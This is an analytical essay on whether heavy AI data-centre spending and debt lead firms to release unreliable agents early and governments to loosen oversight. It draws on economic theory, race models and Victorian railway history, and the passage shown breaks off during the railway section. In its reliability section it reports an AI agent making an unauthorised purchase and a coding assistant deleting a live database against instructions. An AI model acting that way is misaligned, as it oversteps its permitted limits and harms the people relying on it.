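# Does sunk investment in AI infrastructure push unreliable agents into use?

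## The claim and the steps it depends on

AI systems run in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. The largest builders, known as hyperscalers, are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle. They use some of the computing capacity themselves and rent some to AI developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Data centres are very expensive. Some observers suspect that companies release AI products before they work reliably because they have invested so much, and that governments let them because so much economic growth is at stake.

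Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, notes that the four companies' forecasts for the whole year add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that an AI campus drawing a gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He expects the American buildout to average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canal, railway or telecommunications booms took.

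Some of this money is sunk, meaning it has been spent and no later decision can recover it. The cost of a finished data centre is only partly sunk, since its owner can sell it or rent it out, though Van Nieuwerburgh counts the uncertain resale value of these assets among the main risks to investors. Other money is committed, meaning a company has not yet paid it but owes it under contract, for instance in leases, debt or long-term purchases of computing. Bloomberg added up the future leases and purchases that the five hyperscalers have disclosed. The total passes $3 trillion, with $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report of that count. The count includes a few things besides data centres, such as content licences, and excludes existing leases and debts. Meta will pay for some of its leases over as long as 30 years.

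### Agents, reliability and premature deployment

The claim concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by themselves, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or company software. An agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for someone to read. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research by over 100 experts, that agents' failures can do more harm because people may not have the chance to step in first.

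Here, reliability means how consistently an agent does a task correctly and within its instructions, and how bad its failures are. An online shopping agent might find the right item, ask for approval and place the order 99 times, then buy something without asking on the hundredth. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, made an unauthorised purchase of this kind, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites both cases and criticises the usual practice of grading agents by their average success rate, because an average counts a formatting slip and a deleted database equally.

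Rabanser and colleagues borrow their remedy from aviation and nuclear engineering. They measure whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task (consistency), whether it copes with a reworded request or a broken tool (robustness), whether its stated confidence matches its record (predictability), and how often and how badly it breaks its limits (safety). These scores can differ greatly from an agent's success rate. For consistency, they take the share *p* of attempts at a task that succeed and compute (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that fails every time scores 1, because its result never varies. For safety, they multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract the product from 1. If the shopping agent broke its limits only on its hundredth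 run, and the damage was of the worst grade, it would score 0.99. Because such a high score can hide a catastrophic failure, they keep safety out of their overall average and treat any fall in it as a separate, hard constraint. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes this pattern as common among agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic.

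Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models have come out since the paper appeared in February 2026, so it is weaker evidence about the agents now on sale than for the general point that ability can improve without a similar gain in reliability.

Premature deployment means putting an agent to real use before tests show that its failures are rare and mild enough for that use. An agent with permission to alter a bank's records must be more reliable than one that suggests code for a programmer to check, which can err fairly often and still be ready for the job. In aviation, American regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. AI has no equivalent target, and Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give solid,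 quantified assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Some faults appear only in real use. Test results also depend on the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge who marks them, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. So people can reasonably dispute whether a given release was premature, even after something has gone wrong.

### Who makes the claim

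Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, made a version of the argument to the US Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, she said that the technology companies once paid for data centres out of their own revenue and now increasingly borrow, partly through special-purpose vehicles, separate legal entities that borrow to build an asset and often keep the debt off the main company's balance sheet. The revenue that would justify the spending has yet to arrive. She called the result a "race to the bottom" in which the public carries the risk. She said a crash would reach households through index funds, retirement accounts and state pension plans, and a government bailout had "arguably" begun already.

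The harm Myers West describes is financial. She does not discuss agents or say that companies test their products less because of their debt. She attributes the borrowing to a "perceived race between the leading firms" to build very powerful AI. Because rivalry causes the debt in her account, the effects of the two will be hard to separate.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), by Francisco Herrera, a computer scientist at the University of Granada, comes closest to stating the claim about firms. Herrera treats AI as a sequence in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes technical capability possible, and capability may or may not yield productivity. Expectations of future productivity in turn drive investment. If expected productivity stays well above what AI delivers, Herrera writes, the consequences may include overinvestment,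 debt trouble and "pressure to accelerate automation in order to validate prior investment expectations". The paper is vaguer about governments. It says that states may back the buildout without being able to ensure that the public benefits, and that their rules may arrive only after money and habits have locked in a course.

Herrera calls these propositions conceptual and does not present them as tested. Even if they are right, getting from either author's argument to unreliable agents in wide use requires further steps. A company could automate faster with thoroughly tested agents, and a government can be slow without being frightened.

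### The chain for firms

Set out in full, the claim about firms runs as follows.

1. A company has spent, or owes, far more on computing than its AI products earn.
2. Its managers therefore need revenue soon.
3. To get it, they release agents after less testing than they would otherwise have done.
4. The agents fail in use, in ways that more testing would have caught.

The first step leads to the second only if the investment puts pressure on managers now. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure will pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so outside lenders and investors matter more than they did. But a company with large profits from advertising or online shopping can wait longer for its AI products to make money than a company without them. OpenAI is the obvious example of a company without such profits.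 Myers West lists contracts under which it is to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle and $250 billion from Microsoft, and she notes that it will not be able to honour them if its revenue disappoints. The company that builds the data centres is often not the one that releases the agent, and contracts like these would pass the pressure from the first to the second.

The next step looks the weakest. It assumes that agents are the product that brings in the money, that releasing them early brings it in sooner, and that testing is what delays the release. Managers short of revenue could instead raise prices, rent out spare capacity or build more slowly. Saving a few weeks on testing also does little to help pay for a 30-year lease. A defender of the claim can answer that managers have to get through the next fundraising round or quarterly report, not all 30 years at once, and a few weeks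 can matter a great deal for that.

The word "otherwise" in the third step means that the same company, with the same rivals and the same product but less money at stake, would have tested for longer. Showing that a company released an agent too early is therefore not enough to support the claim. Investment pressure is the push to release early, or to regulate lightly, because of money already spent or committed. Race pressure is the push to release early because a rival firm or country might get there first, whatever anyone has spent. Both would lead to hurried releases, but only investment pressure would make the companies that owe the most relative to their income hurry the most among those in the same race.

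The final step assumes that laboratory tests can find an agent's faults. If a fault appears only in real use, more time in the laboratory would not have caught it, so the debt is not the reason it reached users.

### The chain for governments

The claim about governments has the same shape.

1. Economic growth, share prices and pensions come to rest on the buildout.
2. Officials fear anything that might stop it.
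3. They weaken oversight of AI companies, or decline to introduce it.
4. Unreliable agents stay in use that a stricter government would have held back.

Oversight here means outside checks on AI companies: laws, required tests, audits, inspections, release controls and prosecutions. The fear in the second step resembles the one behind "too big to fail", a phrase for a firm whose collapse would hurt the economy so much that people expect the government to rescue it. The first step is at least plausible because, according to Myers West, about 60% of Americans own shares and seven large technology companies make up around a third of the market.

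It is less obvious that fear of a crash leads to weak oversight. A rule that agents must pass an outside test before release does not stop anyone from building a data centre. Officials would fear such a rule only if they believed that the test would delay the product, the delay would cut revenue, lenders and shareholders would lose confidence, and construction would stop. They would also have to worry about this more than about a disastrous failure by an untested agent, which might itself set off the crash. An official who fears a crash could therefore sensibly demand more testing. A government can also support a company financially while inspecting it more closely, so financial support alone does not show that officials have been lenient on safety.

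The two chains can operate separately, though each would strengthen the other. Weak oversight makes it less risky for a company to release an agent early, and the more companies spend, the more officials have at stake.

### Rival answers

The main alternative explanation, from Bengio and colleagues, is competition. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, and countries face a similar choice, so rivalry could produce all the haste even without sunk investment. A second objection is that there is less haste than there seems to be, because customers abandon unreliable products, investors mark down the companies that sell them, and courts can make those companies pay damages. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain, though, how well existing liability law fits harms done by AI. A third objection is that light oversight may be good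 policy, since governments that write rules before they understand a technology can entrench measures that do not work.

### Why the evidence comes in pieces

Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would have the same companies build the same agents with and without the debt. There is also little natural variation to study, because only a handful of companies are involved and their spending has risen together while they raced one another, so investment pressure and race pressure have grown at the same time. The most useful records would show who wanted more testing, who overruled them and why, but these are mostly inside the companies. Bengio and colleagues count this gap between what developers know and what outsiders can see among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers can use economic theory to work out whether sensible managers should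 let past spending affect a release, and when debt might influence them even if past spending should not. Earlier booms and regulated industries show what companies and officials did when a great deal of capital was at stake, though the technologies involved fail in different ways. Statistical studies of airlines, hospitals or factories can separate financial strain from competition far better than studies of a few AI companies can, but they describe other industries. Company and national accounts measure how strong the pressure could be, and the record of releases, delays and new laws shows what people did under it, but usually not why.

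## What economic theory says about money already spent

According to economics textbooks, past spending should not affect a decision. A sunk cost is the same whichever option a manager picks, so it cannot make one option better than another. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates the rule with a man who has paid $12 for a football ticket and then sees a blizzard outside. The $12 is gone whether or not he goes, so he should consider only whether the game is worth sitting in the cold for.

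The claim about firms would fail at its second step if managers always followed this rule and spending changed nothing else about their position. But heavy spending usually comes with things like debt, long contracts and buildings that need customers, which can affect a sensible manager's choice. Managers may also break the rule.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI lab has spent $10 billion developing an agent. If the lab releases the agent now, it earns $3 billion after running costs, with a 10% risk of a failure that costs it $20 billion. If it tests the agent for some months longer, it earns only $1.8 billion because customers sign up later, but the risk falls to 3%.

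- Releasing now is worth 3 − (0.10 × 20) = 1.0.
- Waiting is worth 1.8 − (0.03 × 20) = 1.2.

The lab should wait. Subtracting the 10 it has already spent turns the two figures into −9.0 and −8.8, so waiting is still better by 0.2, as it would be if the lab had spent 1 or 100. The two figures are deliberately close so that modest changes can reverse their order. If testing removed the risk almost entirely, or if delay cost almost nothing, few of the pressures below would change the decision.

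### Idle capacity and bills still to pay

Past spending can change future costs and earnings. A data centre is very expensive to build and cheap to run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *The finances of AI* that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year in operating expenses. At that rate, the running costs would take 42 years to match the cost of building it. Once it is built, the owner gains from any use that brings in more than the running costs, including uses that would never have justified building it. A company with idle chips will therefore accept customers and prices that it would have turned down earlier. This is consistent with the sunk-cost rule, since the owner would do the same if it had received the data centre for free.

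Whether idle capacity leads a company to release an unreliable agent early depends on what else it could do with the chips. If it can rent them out, run its chatbots on them or train its next model while it tests the agent, delay costs little. If it has no other use for them, each month of testing is a month of lost earnings from ageing chips. Spare chips also make testing cheaper. Idle chips therefore give a company a good reason to look for products that use a lot of computing, such as agents, but a much weaker reason to release those agents untested.

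Committed spending differs from money already spent because the lab still has the money or still has to find it. If the lab will owe 2 next year whatever it does, the payment drops out of the comparison just as the 10 does. But the commitment can affect the decision if the lab cannot pay on time. Suppose the 2 falls due before a tested agent would begin to earn. The lab could pay out of the 3 it gets by releasing now, but if it waits, it must borrow for a few months or default. A lender who knew all the figures would make the loan, since waiting is worth more. But lenders rarely see test results, and they may take a request for more time as a sign that the product is in trouble. If the loan costs the lab more than 0.2, waiting is no longer the better choice.

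This pressure comes from a shortage of cash, so it affects OpenAI far more than Alphabet. Suppliers may ease it by accepting late payment from a customer that is likely to recover, because a bankrupt customer pays them nothing.

### The payback window

In June 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball made a commercial argument against delaying model releases, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Ball wrote that labs recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay is "eating into the narrow window that labs have to make ...". He added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies that a government might approve as customers.

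Ball was objecting to government restrictions, not describing how labs treat their own tests. The US government restricted Anthropic's model Fable 5 three days after its release that month and later limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Ball also had an interest in the matter. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) had reported his move to OpenAI eight days before Willison posted the passage. He had also helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, according to his think tank, FAI, in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026).

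Some evidence suggests the window is as short as he says. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025. Revenue from all its products was about $6 billion, and computing to serve customers cost about $4 billion. Salaries, marketing and offices used up nearly all of the remaining $2 billion in gross profit. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook the model within three months of it. Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. They worked from press reports and admit that any choice of which research to count as a cost of GPT-5 is arbitrary, because some of it will also serve later models.

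A gross profit of $2 billion over 18 weeks is about $110 million a week. A week's delay would probably have cost less than that, since the total includes older products that OpenAI would have kept selling. The $5 billion of research does not affect the cost of delay, because a lab that had trained the same model for free would lose just as much by waiting a week. So Ball has identified a high cost of delay, but not an effect of sunk cost. The training bill matters only if investors refuse to pay for the next model until this one has covered its costs. Sevilla and colleagues doubt that investors are so strict, because investors often accept years of losses from a fast-growing company.

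The window also depends on rivals. A delay shortens it because competitors do not wait for the lab before releasing their next models. If they always released them a fixed time after the lab's release, a delay would move the whole window later without shortening it. Ball's argument is therefore largely about race pressure, although he states it in terms of recovering an investment.

### Debt and limited liability

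Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they have put into a company. When a company owes more than it owns, the rest of the loss falls on its lenders and on anyone else with a claim against it. *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, shows that an owner who has borrowed will therefore prefer the project with the wider spread of outcomes when two projects have the same average return. The owner keeps whatever is left after repaying the debt if the project does well, while the lenders bear much of the loss if it does badly.

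In the example, suppose that the lab's owners have only 8 left to lose.

- Releasing now is worth 3 − (0.10 × 8) = 2.2 to the owners.
- Waiting is worth 1.8 − (0.03 × 8) = 1.56 to the owners.

Releasing now is better for the owners, although the agent is no safer and a failure would cost no less. The other 12 of that cost falls on lenders, customers and people the agent has harmed. Their expected loss is 1.2 if the lab releases now and 0.36 if it waits. Subtracting these losses from the owners' figures gives 1.0 and 1.2, as before, so waiting is still better for everyone taken together.

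The result depends on how large the possible loss is relative to the owners' stake. Releasing early earns an extra 1.2 but adds seven percentage points of risk, so the owners prefer it whenever they can lose less than 1.2 ÷ 0.07, or about 17. A company worth several hundred billion dollars would bear the whole loss of 20, so limited liability would give it no reason to release early. A young lab with large debts might bear much less of the loss.

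Past spending can matter indirectly to a sensible owner by reducing what the owner has left to lose. Suppose a lab with no debt started with 18 units of its owners' money and spent 10 on training. If a bad failure would also make the trained model worthless, the owners have only 8 left to lose, so they may release the agent early. Another lab with the same agent and the full 18 still in the bank would wait. This is the closest standard theory comes to the claim that sunk investment causes early release, and the effect depends more on how much the owners have left than on how much they spent.

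James Brander and Tracy Lewis, in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986), modeled two rival firms that decide how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before they know how strong demand will be. The owners of an indebted firm can ignore the outcomes in which lenders take everything, so they plan for high demand and produce a lot. The rival expects this and produces less. Each firm therefore has a reason to borrow, because debt commits it to high output. When both borrow, they produce more and earn less than they would have without debt. Applying the model to release dates requires assuming that an early release, like high output, is most profitable in good conditions. If that is true, debt and rivalry strengthen each other, and a study that treated them as separate causes would miss part of the effect.

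Jensen and Meckling argued that lenders anticipate these risks and charge higher interest from the start, or write conditions into the loan, so that the owners end up paying for the risks they are expected to take. A contract can easily forbid further borrowing, but it can hardly specify how thoroughly a lab must test an agent that does not exist yet. Managers may also be more careful than shareholders would like, because shareholders can spread their money across many companies while a manager depends on one job. Whether indebted firms take more risks with safety is an empirical question, which researchers have studied in other industries. The effect of debt also depends on how a company borrows. A special-purpose vehicle that borrows to build a data centre can protect its parent company from a fall in the building's value, but not from claims over an agent's mistakes.

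Owners can also pass on losses without any debt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of having an agent do a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of having a person check the result, which depends on scarce human time and experience. As the two costs move apart, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm that gives such tasks to agents keeps the savings while other people share the cost of uncaught errors, so using unchecked agents can be profitable for the firm even when it makes society worse off. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with the owners' loss capped at 8. If courts seldom make AI companies pay for these errors, owners' losses are limited just as they are when a company has no money to pay, and this would apply to rich companies as much as poor ones.

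### Escalation of commitment

The managers discussed so far follow the sunk-cost rule, but psychologists have found many people who do not. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more, then noticed that both trips were on the same weekend. Of the 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets to a university theatre, randomly charging buyers the full price of $15 or giving them a discount of $2 or $7. During the first half of the season, buyers who paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and each discount group averaged 3.3. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the difference disappeared in the second half of the season.

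Their business example is more relevant to AI. Students imagined that they ran an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, and that another firm had just started selling a faster and cheaper one. When the company had already finished 90% of a $10 million project, 41 of 48 students would have spent the last million. When it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 would have spent a million on the same plane. In another version, students whose company had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% among the others. Taking economics courses did not reduce the effect.

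In *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw tested whether responsibility for a first investment affects later spending. Business students played a manager dividing $20 million in research money between a company's two divisions, one of which had already received funding. Some students had chosen that division themselves, while others had inherited the choice from a predecessor. All of them were told how the division had done since. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave it about $13 million, while the other groups gave it around $8 million to $9 million. Staw took this as self-justification, in which people put in more money to avoid admitting they had been wrong.

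Later attempts to repeat Staw's result have gone less well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two. Białek and colleagues (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. The atlas classes the other, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), as mixed. Evidence about who is prone to the error is also inconsistent. *Sunk cost fallacy*, an entry in a glossary of behavioural economics, cites research in which people who reflected more carefully were less affected by sunk costs, but Białek and colleagues found that reflection did not predict escalation. Arkes and Blumer's broader effect does not depend on Staw's, but the evidence for it also comes mostly from students answering questions about imaginary money.

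Even a robust sunk-cost effect would not lead directly to premature deployment. People in these experiments continue with a failing project, which at an AI company would mean building more data centres after demand had disappointed, or paying for another year's work on an agent that does not sell. Managers who did not want to waste their investment might even test more, to protect it. Past investment is more likely to cause early release by making managers too optimistic, just as students who had already invested rated the plane's chances more highly. Test results for agents are often ambiguous, and managers who want good news can interpret them favourably. In the worked example, if testing always removes 70% of the risk, managers would choose to release once they believed that the present risk was below about 8.6%, when it is really 10%. They could do so without anyone mentioning the 10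 billion, and they would think that they were following the rule.

Governments can make the same mistake, and companies can try to profit from it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start new plants before opponents could organise. Once the industry had a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, which is a little too quick. A government considering whether to cancel a nearly finished plant should compare everything the plant will produce with the small amount left to pay, so each dollar the builders spend does strengthen the case for finishing. It does not strengthen the case for excusing the plant from inspection, because a dangerous plant is just as dangerous however much it cost. The same distinction applies to data centres and the agents that run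 in them.

### Forces in favour of waiting

Several forces push the other way, and some grow with investment. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck studied decisions that are hard to reverse, have uncertain results and can be put off. A firm that acts at once gives up the chance to learn more first. They call this chance an option and show how to price it. The firm should act only if the gain covers the price of the lost option as well as the ordinary costs.

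Suppose that the 10% risk in the worked example is the chance that the agent has a serious hidden fault, that testing finds the fault seven times in ten, and that the lab cannot repair a fault it finds and must abandon the agent. A lab that waits will then release the agent 93 times in 100, and in 3 of those it will suffer the failure. Waiting is worth (0.93 × 1.8) − (0.03 × 20), or about 1.07, which is still more than 1.0. But if the lab had to release the agent whatever the test results, waiting would be worth 1.8 − (0.10 × 20) = −0.2. Waiting is worthwhile only because the lab can act on what it learns. If a lab needs revenue too badly to abandon a faulty agent, testing only adds expense. Committed spending can therefore lead a company to release a faulty agent even if it tests for as long as its rivals do.

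A lab can also learn by releasing an agent, because some faults appear only in real use. It may learn more from a small trial in which a human approves every purchase or deletion than from months of laboratory testing. Dixit and Pindyck's argument is strongest against steps that a company cannot reverse. A company can easily end a trial with fifty customers, but it may not be able to restore a database that its agent has deleted.

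Reputation also gives a company reason for care, because a disaster can lose it future profits from customers it expects to keep for years. Heavy investment can increase that stake. An owner of data centres that need customers for decades has more reason to protect its name than a firm that could close next month. Whether this outweighs the risk-taking that limited liability encourages depends on who will receive the future profits. If shareholders will, a large buildout raises what they can lose, perhaps beyond the 17 at which the lab in the example starts to prefer waiting. If most of the money will go to lenders, shareholders have little to protect. By this reasoning, the ratio of debt to the company's value should affect its caution more than the amount it has spent.

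Customers may also pay for safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation, and Tsoy assumes that the provider suffers no direct loss. Each agency's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the amount of safety training data, *b* is the cost of the errors that training can reduce, and β determines how quickly that cost falls. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of these errors. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. A safer model saves the agencies money, and the provider can take a share of the saving through the fee. A profit-seeking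 provider therefore has a reason to invest in safety even with no law against accidents and no reputation of its own at risk.

The provider may still invest too little in safety. It receives only part of the savings, and because it bargains with each agency separately, the agencies cannot jointly pay for the extra safety they all want. Having more customers strengthens the provider's incentive, since one round of safety training serves them all. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum safety standard raises investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

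Tsoy's model assumes that buyers can tell how safe the product is, that there is a single provider, and that catastrophic failures do not occur. These assumptions limit how far its results apply to agents. In the worked example, with the owners' losses capped at 8, releasing now was worth 2.2 and waiting 1.56. Buyers would have to pay enough extra for a tested agent to raise the value of waiting by 0.64, or more than a third, before waiting became the better choice. They might pay that much more for an agent that handles bank records, but probably not for one that books restaurants.

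### Race models

The main rival explanation is competition, which can lead a lab to release early even without debt or irrational managers. In the first version of the example, the lab's owners bear the whole loss of 20. If a competitor takes some of the lab's customers while it tests, waiting earns 1.5 instead of 1.8. Waiting is then worth 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, while releasing now is still worth 1.0, so the lab releases early. It does so without having borrowed anything, and regardless of how much it has already spent.

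*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives the best-known formal model of AI races, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends it. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to another.

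Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*, which would give it an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the risk rises to 80%. The leader is safer when its lead is wider, and past spending and debt do not affect its choice.

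*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants in a simple race of this type and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, to test whether they responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. Being behind drove unsafe choices. Like the sunk-cost experiments, this one shows how people behave in a game, and chief executives, who have boards, lawyers and more time to think, may behave differently.

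In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of AI labs' hurry comes from competition. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs choose how much of their computing to spend on making models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, and Gan calls the reduction from a month's delay the value of a month. He asks how large that value must be before a lab accepts another month. The threshold is higher because labs want to win, but also because they prefer earlier profits to later ones and each counts only its own share of a danger that threatens all three.

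In Gan's main scenario, a month's delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by 8.3 percentage points, but the labs still do not slow down. Impatience and the shared danger together account for only 0.75 points of that 8.3-point threshold, so Gan attributes the rest to competition between the labs. The labs finish in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a rule that binds them all. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost.

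Gan says that these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. They are also hard to use against the claim about investment, because Gan sets the strength of competition at whatever value makes the labs spend half their computing on research, as he assumes they do. Any other pressure to hurry, including debt, would therefore be counted as competition. He also assumes that labs discount the future by 0.25% a month, which yields the 0.75 points when three labs each count a third of the danger. If investors demanded 1% a month, or roughly 12% a year, the same two factors would produce about 3 points, leaving much less for competition to explain. Expensive capital could therefore account for part of what looks like racing. The model also concerns the speed of research, and a lab could research quickly while releasing its products with care.

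### Evidence that would tell the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms differ in which companies should hurry most, and in what should make them stop.

| Source of the pressure | Who should hurry most | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity | Companies with chips that nobody is renting | Strong demand for computing from other customers |
| Payments falling due | Labs with little cash and large contracts | New capital, or a supplier that agrees to wait |
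| Limited liability | Companies whose owners have little left to lose | More of the owners' own money, or compulsory insurance |
| Escalation | Managers who approved the spending themselves | New managers, with the finances unchanged |
| Race pressure | Companies just behind a rival, or only just ahead of one | A delay that binds every competitor |

The most useful events change only one of these things. If a lab raised a large sum from shareholders and then lengthened its tests while its rivals kept up their pace, that would point to a shortage of cash or limited liability as the reason its tests had been shorter. If rich and indebted companies alike hurried out releases in the weeks after a competitor's launch, that would point to the race. Releases just before loan payments or fundraising rounds would suggest investment pressure, although a lab might also time the launch of a ready product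 to impress investors.

A company's response to a rule that delayed every company equally would be especially good evidence of why it was hurrying. In the example, the rule would stop the competitor from taking customers during the tests, so waiting would earn 1.8 again and beat releasing now by 1.2 to 1.0. A company that was hurrying only because of its rivals should therefore welcome the rule. A company whose owners had 8 left to lose would still prefer to release, by 2.2 to 1.56, and should oppose the rule even if it trusted every rival to obey. Public statements would be poor evidence of the motive, because blaming competitors makes a company look responsible, while saying it cannot afford to wait frightens its lenders. Internal forecasts would be better evidence, particularly any that compared the cost of a delay with and without a rival's launch, or with and without a payment due.

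## What happened to safety and oversight in the railway and telecoms booms

The AI buildout is still under way, so nobody can yet observe how companies and officials would behave after a crash. Railways in the nineteenth century and telecoms in the 1990s went through the whole cycle. Investors sank huge sums, revenue disappointed, and companies and governments had to decide what to do next. In both cases, if sunk money frightened officials into leniency, oversight should have loosened after the spending, whereas if officials simply preferred light regulation, it should have been light before anyone spent much.

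### The British railway mania

Parliament approved 91 miles of new railway in 1843 and 4,538 miles in 1846. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, estimates that investors put about £44 million into railways in the peak year of 1847, when the national government's budget was about £50 million. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, estimate that railway construction that year equalled 6.7% of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the AI buildout to average 3.6% of GDP.

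Promoters had promised railway lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and earn £2,000 a mile each year. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), the new lines generally cost 50% to 100% more and earned £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Dividends dropped from 7.0% of the capital invested in 1847 to 2.7% by the end of 1850, and shares lost about two-thirds of their value.

Companies still kept building. In 1850 Parliament approved only eight miles of new line, yet investment was higher than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko explains that shareholders would rather finish half-built lines and earn a little than abandon them and earn nothing. As with a nearly finished nuclear plant, that could be a sound reason to complete the lines, but it would not justify running them dangerously.

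Rivalry drove much of the expansion. Campbell and Turner used old timetables to work out which journeys a passenger could make by another route. Among the established companies, the share of routes with no alternative fell from 72% in 1843 to 32% in 1850. They then calculated how much competition each company would have faced if it had merged with others but built nothing, and found that the companies facing the most competition built the most. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would have been better off if none had expanded, but none could risk standing still while the others did. McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, disputes this defence of the managers because the established railways had started the expansion themselves. On either view, competition and investment rose together, as they have in AI.

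Some managers hid the poor returns. George Hudson, who controlled several large lines and was known as the Railway King, turned out in 1849 to have falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko argues that such fraud concealed the poor returns for a while but did not cause them. Other methods were milder, and shareholders sometimes agreed to them. For example, a company might own 100 miles of line and be building 200 more. Once 250 miles were open, it counted the revenue from all 250 but paid dividends only on the capital behind 150, because shares in a new branch usually earned nothing until the whole branch opened.

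### Cutting staff to pay dividends

The closest match to the claim about firms came just before the mania, on the North Midland Railway, according to Turnip Rail's *Calculated to lead to accidents* (2012), a railway history blog post. The company paid no dividend in 1840 and only 3% in 1841. A group of shareholders, joined by Hudson, proposed cutting the yearly wage bill from £40,600 to £22,800. The directors refused, fearing for passengers' safety. After an angry meeting in late 1842, several directors resigned and members of the shareholders' group took their seats.

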